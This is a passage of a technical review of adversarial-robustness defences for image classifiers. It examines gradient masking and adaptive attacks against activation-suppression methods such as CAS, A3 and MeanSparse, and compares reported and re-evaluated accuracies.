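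Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255. These results rivalled those of the best published defences, although the network had no adversarial training. They also showed that attacks on the classifier produced changes people could recognise as features of the target class, which they took as a further sign of robustness.

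Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked it on 100 test images. They added one adaptation at a time:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, made on a version with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
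| Same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with further tuning and a different measure of error | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures are uncertain by several points because they come from 100 images, but the overall fall is far larger than that. AutoAttack, the standard test, had missed most of the successful perturbations. The readable perturbations didn't guarantee robustness either, since a network with little robustness can also produce them.

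Fort found that the first version of this re-evaluation was also flawed, because a bug allowed perturbations up to ten times the permitted size. The table gives the corrected results. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished adversarial images and checking them with a separate program.

### Checks for a defence that discards activations

These cases suggest five checks. If a defence fails one of them, its reported robust accuracy is probably too high.

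1. Accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a classifier that kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack that could set every pixel to any value. The attack must have been failing.
2. Accuracy should level off as the attack takes more steps. If the last increase in steps still lowered it, a longer attack would probably lower it further.
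3. Perturbations made on a smooth substitute for the defence should not beat direct attacks. For SAP, the substitute is the network without pruning. For CrossMax, it is a plain average.
4. Gradient-free attacks should not beat gradient attacks, as one did on Ma and Liang's heartbeat classifier. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists this among the signs of sound gradients.
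5. If the defence is random, the attack should average its gradients over many runs. Otherwise each step responds largely to chance.

The fourth check needs a strong gradient-free attack. Xiao and colleagues tested k-WTA with perturbations transferred from other networks, a test that *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls weak because it was not adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks therefore can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

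A defence can pass the checks without being robust, because every attack used may share the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues also describe a way to test the attack itself, which is to retrain the network's last layer so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then run the attack on the altered network. The attack from the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" found an adversarial example for only 60% of images, so it was too weak to support the claimed result.

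Gradient masking can also occur in networks without jumps or randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong gradient masking in networks that have a well-defined gradient throughout.

### Suppressing channels by their relevance to a class

k-WTA and SAP choose activations by size. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) introduced CAS, which chooses channels by how much they matter for the predicted class. The method came from comparing activations for clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images in the 512-channel second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18.

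Bai and colleagues found that attacked images produced larger activations than clean images and activated the channels more evenly, including channels that clean images of the same class rarely used. Adversarial training largely removed the difference in size, but many of the rarely used channels still became active under attack. The researchers concluded that these channels were redundant and should be suppressed.

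Some of these channels may not be redundant. Bai and colleagues counted activations separately for each class, and a channel that pictures of aeroplanes rarely activate may be important for recognising ships. An attack that makes a classifier label an aeroplane as a ship would probably activate that channel. The activation is noise only if the picture really shows an aeroplane, so a module that suppresses it has to predict the class first.

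CAS makes this prediction inside the network:

1. It averages each channel over all positions in the image.
2. A small auxiliary classifier predicts the class from these averages, using one weight for each combination of channel and class.
3. CAS multiplies each channel by its weight for one class. In training this is the correct class, and in testing it is the class the auxiliary classifier has predicted.
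4. The next layer receives the reweighted channels, in which those with weights near zero have almost vanished.

The training loss includes the auxiliary classifier's error, so the network and the module learn together.

A two-channel example shows both the benefit and the risk. Suppose one channel responds to cats and the other to dogs, with activations of 3 and 2. The auxiliary weights are 1 and 0.1 for "cat", and 0.1 and 1 for "dog". The cat score is 3.2 and the dog score is 2.3, so the module predicts "cat" and multiplies the activations by the cat weights, giving 3 and 0.2. This raises the ratio of cat evidence to dog evidence from 1.5 to 15.

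If an attack moves the original activations to 2.4 and 2.6, the dog score becomes 2.84 and the cat score 2.66, so the module chooses "dog" and passes on 0.24 and 2.6, which strengthens the evidence for the wrong class. The module's choice switches at the point where the two activations are equal, and so would the answer of a classifier that simply compared them. In this example, CAS makes the margin much larger on both sides of the boundary but doesn't move the boundary.

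The choice of class also makes the activations jump at the boundary, from 2.5 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 2.5. CAS is therefore discontinuous, like k-WTA, but only where the auxiliary prediction changes. A gradient computed with the chosen weights held fixed does not reflect this jump.

Bai and colleagues recognised that an attack might fool the auxiliary classifier, so their attacks maximised its error together with the main network's. When they attacked the auxiliary classifier separately, it kept 48.0% accuracy under PGD-20, slightly more than the 46.5% of an adversarially trained network without CAS.

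In their tests with the auxiliary classifier in place, reweighting raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.2% to 48.9%. CAS worked best near the end of the network, where channels are most closely tied to classes. Placing it in the second of the four blocks cut clean accuracy to 71.9% and accuracy under PGD-20 to 40.3%.

### How much of the gain survives stronger attacks

Bai and colleagues combined CAS with standard adversarial training and with two variants of it, TRADES and MART, which use clean and perturbed images together. One of their attacks, C&W, directly reduces the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the end of training:

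| Training method | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.5% | 49.0% | 41.9% |
| With CAS | 48.9% | 53.3% | 44.7% |
| TRADES | 52.8% | 50.9% | 47.5% |
| With CAS | 56.0% | 67.2% | 48.4% |
| MART | 52.7% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| With CAS | 54.4% | 63.2% | 46.4% |

CAS raised accuracy in every column, but the gain varied by attack. With TRADES, it was 16 percentage points against C&W but less than one against AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues attributed the large gains against C&W to wider margins between classes. As the cat and dog example shows, a wider margin can hinder an attack without making the classifier more robust.

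A gradient-free attack that also works on the margin left the standard network with 45.1% accuracy and the CAS network with 83.3%. However, PGD-20 had already cut the CAS network to 48.9%. The gradient-free attack was missing most of the perturbations that PGD could find, so its failure is weak evidence that the network is robust.

For standard training, the AutoAttack gain was 2.8 points at the end of training but only 0.8 when each network was tested at its best point, because the plain network had lost more of its robustness by the end.

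Bai and colleagues argued that CAS does not mask gradients, noting that its accuracy under PGD-20 fell steadily as the budget grew, from 79.2% at 2/255 to 2.5% at 32/255. Under a 100-step averaged attack of the kind used against k-WTA, CAS kept 53.2% accuracy, while their own k-WTA network fell to 16.7%, from 50.7% under PGD-20. CAS therefore avoids the severe failure of k-WTA. But the averaged attack reduced CAS's accuracy less than the 20-step attack did. Neither result rules out a smaller masking effect at 8/255.

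### Suppression or repair

Two later modules also act on features that seem likely to mislead the network. Like CAS, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS, 2021) is based on the idea that non-robust features are concentrated in particular channels. It identifies and suppresses those channels separately for each image.

Feature separation and recalibration (FSR), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides the features into a robust and a non-robust part. It keeps the non-robust part and passes it through a small additional network meant to reduce the adversarial noise. Kim and colleagues argued that discarding non-robust features also discards evidence for the correct class.

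The two-class model supports this argument, since weak features help in it when the perturbation budget is small. Allen-Zhu and Li's partly fragile neurons support it too. Two more recent methods also avoid removing whole channels. A3 rescales them, and MeanSparse removes only small variations around a channel's mean.

Gonçalves and colleagues retrained all three modules in 2026 on the same ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, using the official code and recommended settings. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The "combined" figure in the table counts only images that the network classified correctly when clean and under each of FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W.

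| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | Combined | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 85.04% | 49.12% | 46.05% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 46.97% | 43.40% |
| CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 47.55% | 43.65% |
| FSR | 82.78% | 51.45% | 47.67% | 45.92% |

All three modules improved accuracy under PGD-20, but CAS and CIFS reduced it under AutoAttack. Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lower figure is the better estimate. On this evidence, the two suppression modules made the network slightly less robust and its remaining weaknesses harder for PGD to find.

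The combined column is also consistent with partial gradient masking. AutoAttack's figure was 1.8 points below it for both the plain network and FSR, 3.6 points below it for CAS, and 3.9 points below it for CIFS. The ordinary attacks therefore overestimated robustness about twice as much for the suppression modules as for the other two networks. The published results don't separate AutoAttack's four attacks, so it's unclear which one found the extra errors.

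The reductions of 0.9 and 0.6 points are small but consistent. Gonçalves and colleagues tested two network sizes, three image collections and three training methods. In all 18 combinations, the network had lower AutoAttack accuracy with either CAS or CIFS than without a module.

This conflicts with the results of Bai and colleagues, who found that CAS raised both AutoAttack accuracy and clean accuracy, the latter from 84.3% to 86.8%. In the re-runs, CAS lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. The two groups used different training lengths and settings, which may explain part of the disagreement. Each group was also testing its own method. Bai and colleagues were testing CAS, and Gonçalves and colleagues used the re-runs as a comparison for A3. An independent evaluation with attacks designed for CAS and CIFS would be more reliable than either group's results.

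FSR did better, with AutoAttack accuracy above the plain network's in 14 of the 18 combinations and below it in the other four. Its largest gain was the 1.6 points in the table, and its largest loss was 1.8 points, on CIFAR-100 with a bigger network trained with MART.

Extra capacity may account for some of FSR's advantage over CAS and CIFS. FSR adds 1.26 million adjustable weights to the ResNet-18, an increase of about 11%, and Gonçalves and colleagues object that its repair network differs little from the layers already there. The re-runs had no control like Xie and colleagues' "null" block, so they don't show that FSR's gains come from recovering useful cues.

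## Amplifying and attenuating activations: the A3 module

Gonçalves and colleagues ran those comparisons to evaluate their own module, Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3), published in June 2026. For each image, A3 divides the channels into two groups and shrinks one group more than the other. On CIFAR-10, adding A3 to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points under PGD-20 but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack. The paper's ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, help explain the difference.

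### How the module rescales channels

The idea behind A3 comes from out-of-distribution detection, which identifies images that belong to none of the classes a network was trained on. Some detectors multiply the activations by a factor that depends on the largest activations' share of the total, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Gonçalves and colleagues regard attacked images as another kind of unfamiliar image. They could not reuse the factor unchanged, because selecting the largest activations creates the same sudden jumps as k-winners-take-all, and the exponential in the formula can produce very large values. A3 replaces the selection with a learned mask and the exponential with a logarithm.

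For each image, the module works as follows:

1. It averages each channel over all positions.
2. It multiplies the list of averages by a learned table of weights, which gives every channel a mask score u.
3. It turns each score into a mask value m between 0 and 1.
4. It adds up the absolute activations. The sum over all channels is s₁. The sum s₂ counts each channel in proportion to its mask value.
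5. It computes the factor f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁), which lies between 0 and 1.
6. It rescales the channels. Attenuation multiplies masked channels (m = 1) by 1 − f and the others (m = 0) by f. Amplification multiplies them by 1 + f and 2 − f.

The third step uses a Gumbel-Softmax, a standard way to make yes-or-no choices trainable. For two options, it simplifies to

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u + g)/τ))

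where g is a random number centred on zero. Gonçalves and colleagues set τ to 0.1, which pushes most mask values close to 0 or 1.

Suppose the activations of an image add up to s₁ = 1000 and the masked channels hold half of that, so s₂ = 500. Then f = 6.22 / 6.91 ≈ 0.90. Attenuation multiplies the masked channels by about 0.10 and the rest by about 0.90, while amplification multiplies them by 1.90 and 1.10.

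If the unmasked channels supply 3 units of evidence for the correct class and the masked channels supply 4 units against it, the classifier is wrong. Attenuation changes the balance to 2.7 against 0.4, which corrects the error. Amplification changes it to 3.3 against 7.6, which makes the error worse. A3 therefore uses amplification only in training, as an example of what the network should avoid, and uses only attenuation at test time.

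The logarithm keeps f high even if the masked channels hold a small share of the total. With s₂ = 100, f is still 0.67. At s₂ ≈ 31, about 3% of the total, f is 0.5 and attenuation halves every channel. This uniform gain cannot make a classifier more robust. If the share is smaller still, attenuation shrinks the unmasked channels more than the masked ones. With the simpler formula f = s₂/s₁, f would be 0.5 when the masked channels held 50% of the total.

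Nothing in these formulas identifies the harmful channels. The mask has to learn which they are from the training losses.

In a ResNet-18, the A3 module comes after the last of the four main blocks, so only an averaging step and the final layer follow it. Its 512 × 512 weight matrix makes the network about 2% larger. FSR adds almost five times as many weights as A3 does.

### Training against an amplified copy

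A3 adds two terms to the usual adversarial training loss. Both compare the network's attenuated output with an amplified version.

The first is a ranking loss:

max(0, error of the attenuated output on the attacked image − error of the amplified output on the clean image)

The error is the cross-entropy, which equals −ln p when the network gives the correct class a probability of p. If the attenuated output gives the correct class 40% on the attacked image and the amplified output gives it 90% on the clean image, their errors are 0.92 and 0.11, and the ranking loss is the difference, 0.81. Training can reduce this loss by improving the attenuated output or by making the amplified one worse. Once the attenuated output has the lower error, the loss is zero and no longer affects training.

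The second is a contrastive loss. Let A be the similarity between the attenuated scores for the attacked image and the attenuated scores for the clean image. Let B be the similarity between the attenuated scores for the attacked image and the amplified scores for the clean image. The loss is

−ln [ e^(A/10) / (e^(A/10) + e^(B/10)) ]

The loss falls when an attack changes the attenuated scores less, or when amplification changes them more. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two lists of scores, which ignores their size. If amplification only multiplied all the scores by a constant, A and B would be equal and the loss would stay at about 0.69. The mask can lower the loss only if it selects channels whose rescaling changes the class scores relative to one another.

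The ranking loss has no such safeguard, because cross-entropy depends on the size of the scores. If there are two classes and the correct one scores 2 lower than the other, the cross-entropy is 2.13. Halving both scores lowers it to 1.31, and multiplying them by 1.5 raises it to 3.05, but the classification is wrong in all three cases. On misclassified images, a network can reduce the ranking loss by shrinking its attenuated scores, without correcting any mistakes.

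### Results on three image collections

Gonçalves and colleagues tested A3 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They used two networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-34-10, and three training methods: standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART. Training ran for 100 passes through the data, with ten steps of PGD against each batch. The budget was 8/255 in training and in the main tests.

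A3 raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all 18 combinations of image collection, network and training method, by between 0.9 and 4.3 points. These are its average gains over the same network without a module:

| Image collection | Gain under PGD-20 | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.3 points | 2.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.4 points | 2.7 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |

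In 16 of the 18 combinations, A3 also had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the eight modules compared, though its lead was under a quarter of a point in three of them. The exceptions were the larger network on Tiny ImageNet with TRADES and with MART, where a 2025 module called EMFF did better. Accuracy on clean images fell in 13 combinations, by at most 2.1 points.

The consistent AutoAttack gains are good evidence that A3 helps under these training conditions, but its gain might be larger or smaller with a different training recipe. Measured robustness depends heavily on experimental details, as Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) point out in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, which compares training methods using the same networks and the same ways of varying the training images.

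### Switching the module off

One ablation separates what the network learned in training with A3 from what the module does at test time. Gonçalves and colleagues replaced the module in the trained ResNet-18 with a step that passes the activations on unchanged, which leaves an ordinary ResNet-18 whose weights come from training with A3.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | No module | Trained with A3, module off | Trained with A3, module on |
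|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.04% | 85.11% | 84.37% |
| FGSM | 56.96% | 57.78% | 62.43% |
| PGD-20 | 49.12% | 51.56% | 58.66% |
| PGD-100 | 47.51% | 48.87% | 57.01% |
| C&W | 48.19% | 51.62% | 52.33% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 46.72% | 47.28% |

Training with A3 added 2.44 points under both PGD-20 and AutoAttack, even with the module turned off at test time. Turning it on added a further 7.10 points under PGD-20 but only 0.56 under AutoAttack, which is 56 of the 10,000 test images. Training therefore accounts for about four fifths of the AutoAttack gain but only about a quarter of the PGD-20 gain, and the rest comes from scaling activations at test time.

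With the A3 module off, the network keeps most of its gain in robustness and classifies clean images slightly better, so A3 looks more like a training method than a filter.

Other ablations help show which part of the training produced the gain. When Gonçalves and colleagues dropped the ranking loss, AutoAttack accuracy with the module on fell from 47.28% to 45.41%. When they replaced it with the ordinary error of the attenuated output on attacked images, accuracy was 46.73%. In standard adversarial training, that error is already the main loss, so the replacement doubled its weight. Most of the AutoAttack gain therefore remained without the ranking loss, though the contrastive loss still used the amplified copy.

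The contrastive loss may help for a reason unrelated to scaling. It trains the network to give similar scores to clean and attacked versions of an image, much as TRADES does. TRADES alone raised the plain ResNet-18's accuracy to 46.98% under AutoAttack. Matching scores cannot be the whole explanation, because adding A3 to TRADES gave a further 2.3 points. Training a plain ResNet-18 to match its clean and attacked scores in the same way, with no module and no amplified copy, would show how much the module contributes.

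### What the masked channels carry

In the ablations, deleting the masked channels and leaving the rest at full strength gave 85.04% accuracy on clean images and 46.55% under AutoAttack, almost the same as leaving every channel unchanged. If the masked channels had carried most of the attacker's disturbance, deleting them should have made the classifier much more robust. Keeping only the masked channels gave 32.40% accuracy on clean images, so they contain some class information, but much less than the others.

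Amplifying the masked channels also did little harm. AutoAttack accuracy fell only to 45.92%, still above the 44.28% of the network trained without A3. Accuracy rises from amplification to no scaling to attenuation, as the design predicts, but the whole range is 1.4 points. Each version faced its own attack, so the attacker could adjust to the scaling and exploit the other channels when the masked ones counted for less.

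Gonçalves and colleagues interpret the deletion result differently. Deletion reached 51.02% under PGD-20 and attenuation reached 58.66%, so they conclude, like the creators of FSR, that discarding non-robust features loses useful information. But deletion barely reduced accuracy on clean images, and under AutoAttack it was only 0.7 points worse than attenuation. The lost information therefore explains little of the 7.6-point difference under PGD-20.

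Gonçalves and colleagues also plot the average size of the activations. In a plain ResNet-18, clean and attacked images give similar distributions. In the network trained with A3, attacked images produce an additional group of weak activations, which attenuation pushes close to zero. They suggest that these activations come from the perturbation. The plot shows that the network responds differently to clean and attacked images, but it does not establish a higher signal-to-noise ratio because it does not measure the evidence that separates one class from another.

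### Smaller scores can misdirect PGD

The large gain under PGD-20 probably comes from the loss that the attack uses. FGSM and both PGD tests follow the gradient of the cross-entropy, while C&W uses the margin. In the switch-off experiment, turning the module on raised accuracy by 4.7 to 8.1 points under the three cross-entropy attacks, but by only 0.7 points under C&W. With the module on, 30 steps of C&W also caused more errors than 100 steps of PGD, although PGD-100 was slightly stronger against the plain network.

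Attenuation shrinks every channel to some extent, and in a ResNet-18 the final layer turns the rescaled channels almost directly into class scores. Smaller scores make the network less confident. Under PGD-20, the average confidence of correct predictions was 80.1% in the plain network, 60.9% with attenuation and 92.7% with amplification. Gonçalves and colleagues present the lower confidence as a benefit because wrong predictions become less confident too. But dividing all the scores by a constant greater than 1 would also lower confidence, without making the network more robust.

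Small scores can weaken an attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy. Croce and Hein write out this gradient, in which each wrong class is weighted by its softmax probability. Suppose the correct class scores 3, its nearest rival 2.5 and eight other classes 0. The rival then has 60% of the probability that goes to wrong classes, so the attack is aimed mainly at raising the rival's score. If all the scores are five times smaller, the rival's share drops to 17%. The same perturbations would still change the predicted class, but the attack is now aimed mainly at the eight classes that are far behind. An attack on the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival still targets that rival, because dividing the scores does not change the direction of the margin's gradient.

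Croce and Hein demonstrated that very large scores could make the gradient vanish. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues found the reverse problem, in which enlarging the scores strengthened the attack. Their paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), examined GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images near a class boundary. GAIRAT had a reported accuracy of 53.76% under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell to 43.89% when they multiplied the scores by ten inside the attack. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, the same change weakened PGD, and accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. A tester therefore has to try a range of multipliers.

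The other A3 ablations fit this explanation. All of these results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training:

| Version | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 49.12% | 44.28% | 4.8 points |
| A3 | 58.66% | 47.28% | 11.4 points |
| A3 switched off | 51.56% | 46.72% | 4.8 points |
| A3 placed after the first block | 52.12% | 47.02% | 5.1 points |
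| A3 with f = s₂/s₁ | 51.95% | 46.85% | 5.1 points |
| A3 without the ranking loss | 51.41% | 45.41% | 6.0 points |

Moving the module to the first block, far from the class scores, removed most of the PGD-20 gain but hardly changed accuracy under AutoAttack. Replacing the logarithm with a simple ratio had a similar effect. Removing the ranking loss, the term that depends on the size of the scores, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points under PGD-20 and 1.9 under AutoAttack.

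This evidence is indirect, because Gonçalves and colleagues did not rescale the scores inside the attack. It also does not explain why the gains under PGD-20 and AutoAttack were so similar on Tiny ImageNet. Perhaps networks trained on this harder dataset already spread their probability over many classes, so shrinking the scores changes less.

### The case against gradient masking

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that A3 does not rely on gradient masking. In the paper's supplement, they report three of the usual checks. Accuracy fell as PGD took more steps, from 1 to 200, and also as the budget grew from 2/255 to 64/255. Square Attack was weaker than the three attacks in AutoAttack that use gradients.

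These results are evidence against a severe failure like that of k-winners-take-all. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that a cross-entropy attack follows a poor direction, because every attack in the first two checks used PGD, and taking more steps does not correct the direction. The GAIRAT paper had reported little further loss under 200 small steps of PGD, yet multiplying the scores revealed about ten points of false robustness.

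The comparison with Square Attack can also fail to reveal the problem. One CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested kept 61.30% accuracy against Square Attack, 56.64% against their PGD with cross-entropy, and only 35.93% against their version of PGD that is unaffected by the size of the scores. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the weakest, as it should be, but the cross-entropy result was still more than 20 points too high. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the two versions of PGD differed by only half a point.

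Gonçalves and colleagues also stress that every step of A3 is differentiable, but a well-defined gradient can still be too small to guide an attack. With τ = 0.1 and no random term, a channel's mask value changes at a rate of 2.5 per unit of mask score when the score is 0, but only about 0.0005 when the score is 1. At a score of 1, an attacker who could benefit from switching the channel's mask off would get almost no signal to do so.

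Their other argument uses a hard mask, which sets m to 1 if the mask score is positive and to 0 otherwise. This version still improved on the plain ResNet-18, so the benefit does not depend entirely on the Gumbel-Softmax. It kept 2.6 points of A3's 3.0-point gain under AutoAttack, but only 3.1 of 9.5 under PGD-20. In the larger network, it kept 1.6 of 3.4 points under AutoAttack and 3.4 of 6.8 under PGD-20. The result supports a real gain from A3, but not the full PGD-20 figure for ResNet-18. Because the hard mask removes both the randomness and the smooth gradient, the experiment cannot show which produced the additional PGD gain.

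### Attacks still to be run

The 47.28% accuracy under AutoAttack is much more credible than the 58.66% under PGD-20 because AutoAttack uses a scale-free measure of error, but an attack designed for A3 might lower it further. In Croce and Hein's tests, even k-winners-take-all kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the adaptive attack eliminated nearly all of it. The A3 supplement contains no attack designed for the module, and none appears to have been published since, as of October 2026.

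Such an attack would first have to deal with the random term in the mask. Gonçalves and colleagues do not say whether this term stays on at test time. If it does, a channel with a mask score of 1 is masked in only about 73% of runs, so the attack should average its gradients over several runs. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step when they attack random defences. They also leave out FAB, because its perturbations end so close to the class boundary that a small random change can undo them. The A3 evaluation included FAB, which is part of the version of AutoAttack for networks without randomness, so it used the wrong version if the random term was on. If the term was off, the attack should try a larger τ when it computes gradients, so that the mask gives useful gradients over a wider range of scores.

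A second test would be to make perturbations with A3 switched off and apply them to the network with A3 on. The two versions share all their other weights and have almost the same accuracy on clean images, so many perturbations should work on both. If PGD-20 perturbations from the switched-off network reduced A3's accuracy to well below 58.66%, that would show directly that PGD had been missing errors. The test would be stronger if it also used perturbations made on a version with the masked channels deleted.

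The tester should also repeat PGD with the scores multiplied by a range of constants, and with a scale-free, margin-based measure of error. It is most important to combine these changes with averaged gradients, because neither is enough alone if the mask's randomness hides the gradient's direction and the cross-entropy points to the wrong classes.

These attacks can only lower the 47.28% figure or leave it unchanged. With A3 off, the network has no mask to complicate the attack, so the 46.72% figure should be more reliable. If a stronger attack caused errors on just 57 more test images with A3 on, and no more with it off, the classifier would be more robust without the module.

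## Removing small variations around the mean: MeanSparse

A3 needs its own training run, and most of its AutoAttack gain comes from that training. MeanSparse, first published in June 2024, does not change a trained network's weights. It adds an operation after the activation functions that removes small variations in each channel, so any gain must come from the operation's effect on the activations. MeanSparse appeared to set records on three image datasets when tested with AutoAttack, but an attack that took the operation into account then removed the whole gain.

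### How the operation works

MeanSparse starts from an adversarially trained network and changes it in three steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel's activations.
2. Choose a number α, which sets each channel's threshold at ασ.
3. After the activation function, apply this rule to every activation a:

M(a) = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ

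M(a) = a otherwise

Take a channel with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and let α be 0.2. The threshold is 0.1, so every value from 0.9 to 1.1 becomes 1.0:

before: 0.93, 1.06, 1.30, 0.40

after: 1.00, 1.00, 1.30, 0.40

If an attack raises all four activations by 0.03, the first two still come out as 1.00 and only the other two change, so the operation removes half the disturbance. It also removes less than 2% of the image's own variation, measured by squared distance from the mean. MeanSparse relies on this difference. It argues that small variations around the mean hardly matter for accuracy, while removing them strongly weakens a perturbation.

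Many other methods replace small activations with zero, but MeanSparse can leave a value near zero unchanged, as it does with 0.40 in the example. The mean is a safer replacement than zero because the later layers were trained with each channel at its usual level. Setting a value of 1.06 to zero would change the input to those layers far more than setting it to the mean of 1.00.

The threshold is proportional to σ, so it adjusts to the size of each channel's activations. Its only free setting is α. At α = 0 the network is unchanged, and larger values erase more. If a channel's activations follow a bell curve, the effect is easy to calculate:

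| α | Activations set to the mean | Variation removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 3.1% |
| 1.0 | 68.3% | 19.9% |

For small α, doubling the threshold doubles the share of activations it affects but removes about eight times as much variation. A designer can therefore raise α in steps and stop before clean accuracy falls noticeably. Choosing α by robust accuracy is riskier. If the operation interferes with the attack used to measure that accuracy, the designer will end up choosing the value that hinders the attack most, whether or not the network has become harder to fool.

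### Jumps at the edge of the band

The four activations in the example all stayed on the same side of the threshold. An activation that crosses it jumps in value, because in that channel 1.10 becomes 1.00 but 1.11 stays at 1.11.

The table below shows how this can help or hurt. In the first two rows, the channel is evidence against the correct class, and the margin is 0.25 − 3(a − 1). In the third row, it is evidence for the correct class, and the margin is 3(a − 1) − 0.20.

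| What the attack does to the activation | Margin without MeanSparse | Margin with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it from 1.06 to 1.09 | 0.07 to −0.02 | 0.25 to 0.25 |
| Raises it from 1.06 to 1.11 | 0.07 to −0.08 | 0.25 to −0.08 |
| Lowers it from 1.12 to 1.09 | 0.16 to 0.07 | 0.16 to −0.20 |

In the first row, MeanSparse prevents an error. In the second, it more than triples the clean margin, but the same perturbation still causes an error. In the third, it causes an error that the original network would not have made, because it removes evidence that the attack had only weakened.

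These effects nearly cancel in a channel whose activations follow a bell curve. Suppose an attack raises every activation in the example channel by 0.03. About 13% of the outputs do not move, 82% move by 0.03, and almost 5% jump by an average of 0.115. The jumps offset nearly all the blocked movement, so the average shift falls by only 0.2%, the same proportion as the variation removed. The average squared shift, which gives large jumps more weight, rises by about half. On this calculation, MeanSparse does not raise the signal-to-noise ratio.

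The two-class model leads to the same conclusion. Soft-thresholding the means of its features restored robustness by dropping the 10,000 weak ones, but MeanSparse acts on individual values. With α = 0.2, it sets about 16% of each weak feature's values to the mean, but the feature's average still differs between the classes by almost as much as before. The attacker can still reverse that difference, so robust accuracy stays at about 7.8%.

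Activations in a real network need not follow a bell curve. If a channel usually stays close to one background level and occasionally responds strongly, few values lie near the edges of the range that MeanSparse flattens, and most of the noise it blocks stays blocked. MeanSparse could bring a real gain in such channels, but experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks have enough of them.

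### The reported gains

The designers added MeanSparse to networks that already had some of the highest robust accuracies on record. These are the results under standard AutoAttack:

| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% to 93.60% | 73.71% to 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% to 75.13% | 42.67% to 44.78% |
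| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.92% to 78.80% | 59.56% to 62.12% |

The clean accuracies for Swin-L come from Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, which copies the RobustBench project's description and list of downloadable models. Swin-L is a large vision transformer, although MeanSparse was presented by its designers as a method for convolutional networks.

Earlier results were more modest. On RaWideResNet-70-16, a wide residual network with a modified architecture, MeanSparse raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%. The first ImageNet result was 59.64%, a gain of 0.08 points.

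MeanSparse lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.12 points in all three tests, which supports the designers' claim that the networks hardly need the variation it removes. The evidence for their other claim, that this variation carries much of the perturbation, depends on whether AutoAttack found the perturbations that existed.

There was reason to doubt that it had, because inside the band the output is always μ, so the gradient with respect to the activation is exactly zero. In the second row of the margin table, an attacker who raises the activation by 0.05 succeeds, but can't tell from the gradient that raising it would help. AutoAttack's two versions of PGD follow the network's own gradient unless the tester supplies another one.

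With α = 0.2 and bell-shaped activations, each operation blocks the gradient through about 16% of its inputs. If ten such operations in a row blocked their inputs independently, about 18% of the routes from a pixel to a class score would remain open. Residual connections bypass some layers, so a smaller share of routes may be blocked in the tested networks. Square Attack avoids this problem but can't be relied on to find the adversarial examples that PGD misses.

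### Attacking through a smooth substitute

The standard way for attackers to get around an operation like this is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It computes the scores with the real network and the gradient with a smoother substitute, as in the attack that defeated SAP.

For MeanSparse, the obvious substitute passes every activation on unchanged. This closely matches the operation's average effect in the bell-curve example, where a small increase in the inputs raises the outputs by 99.8% as much on average. The operation's own gradient averages only 0.84 because it is zero inside the band and misses the jumps at its edges.

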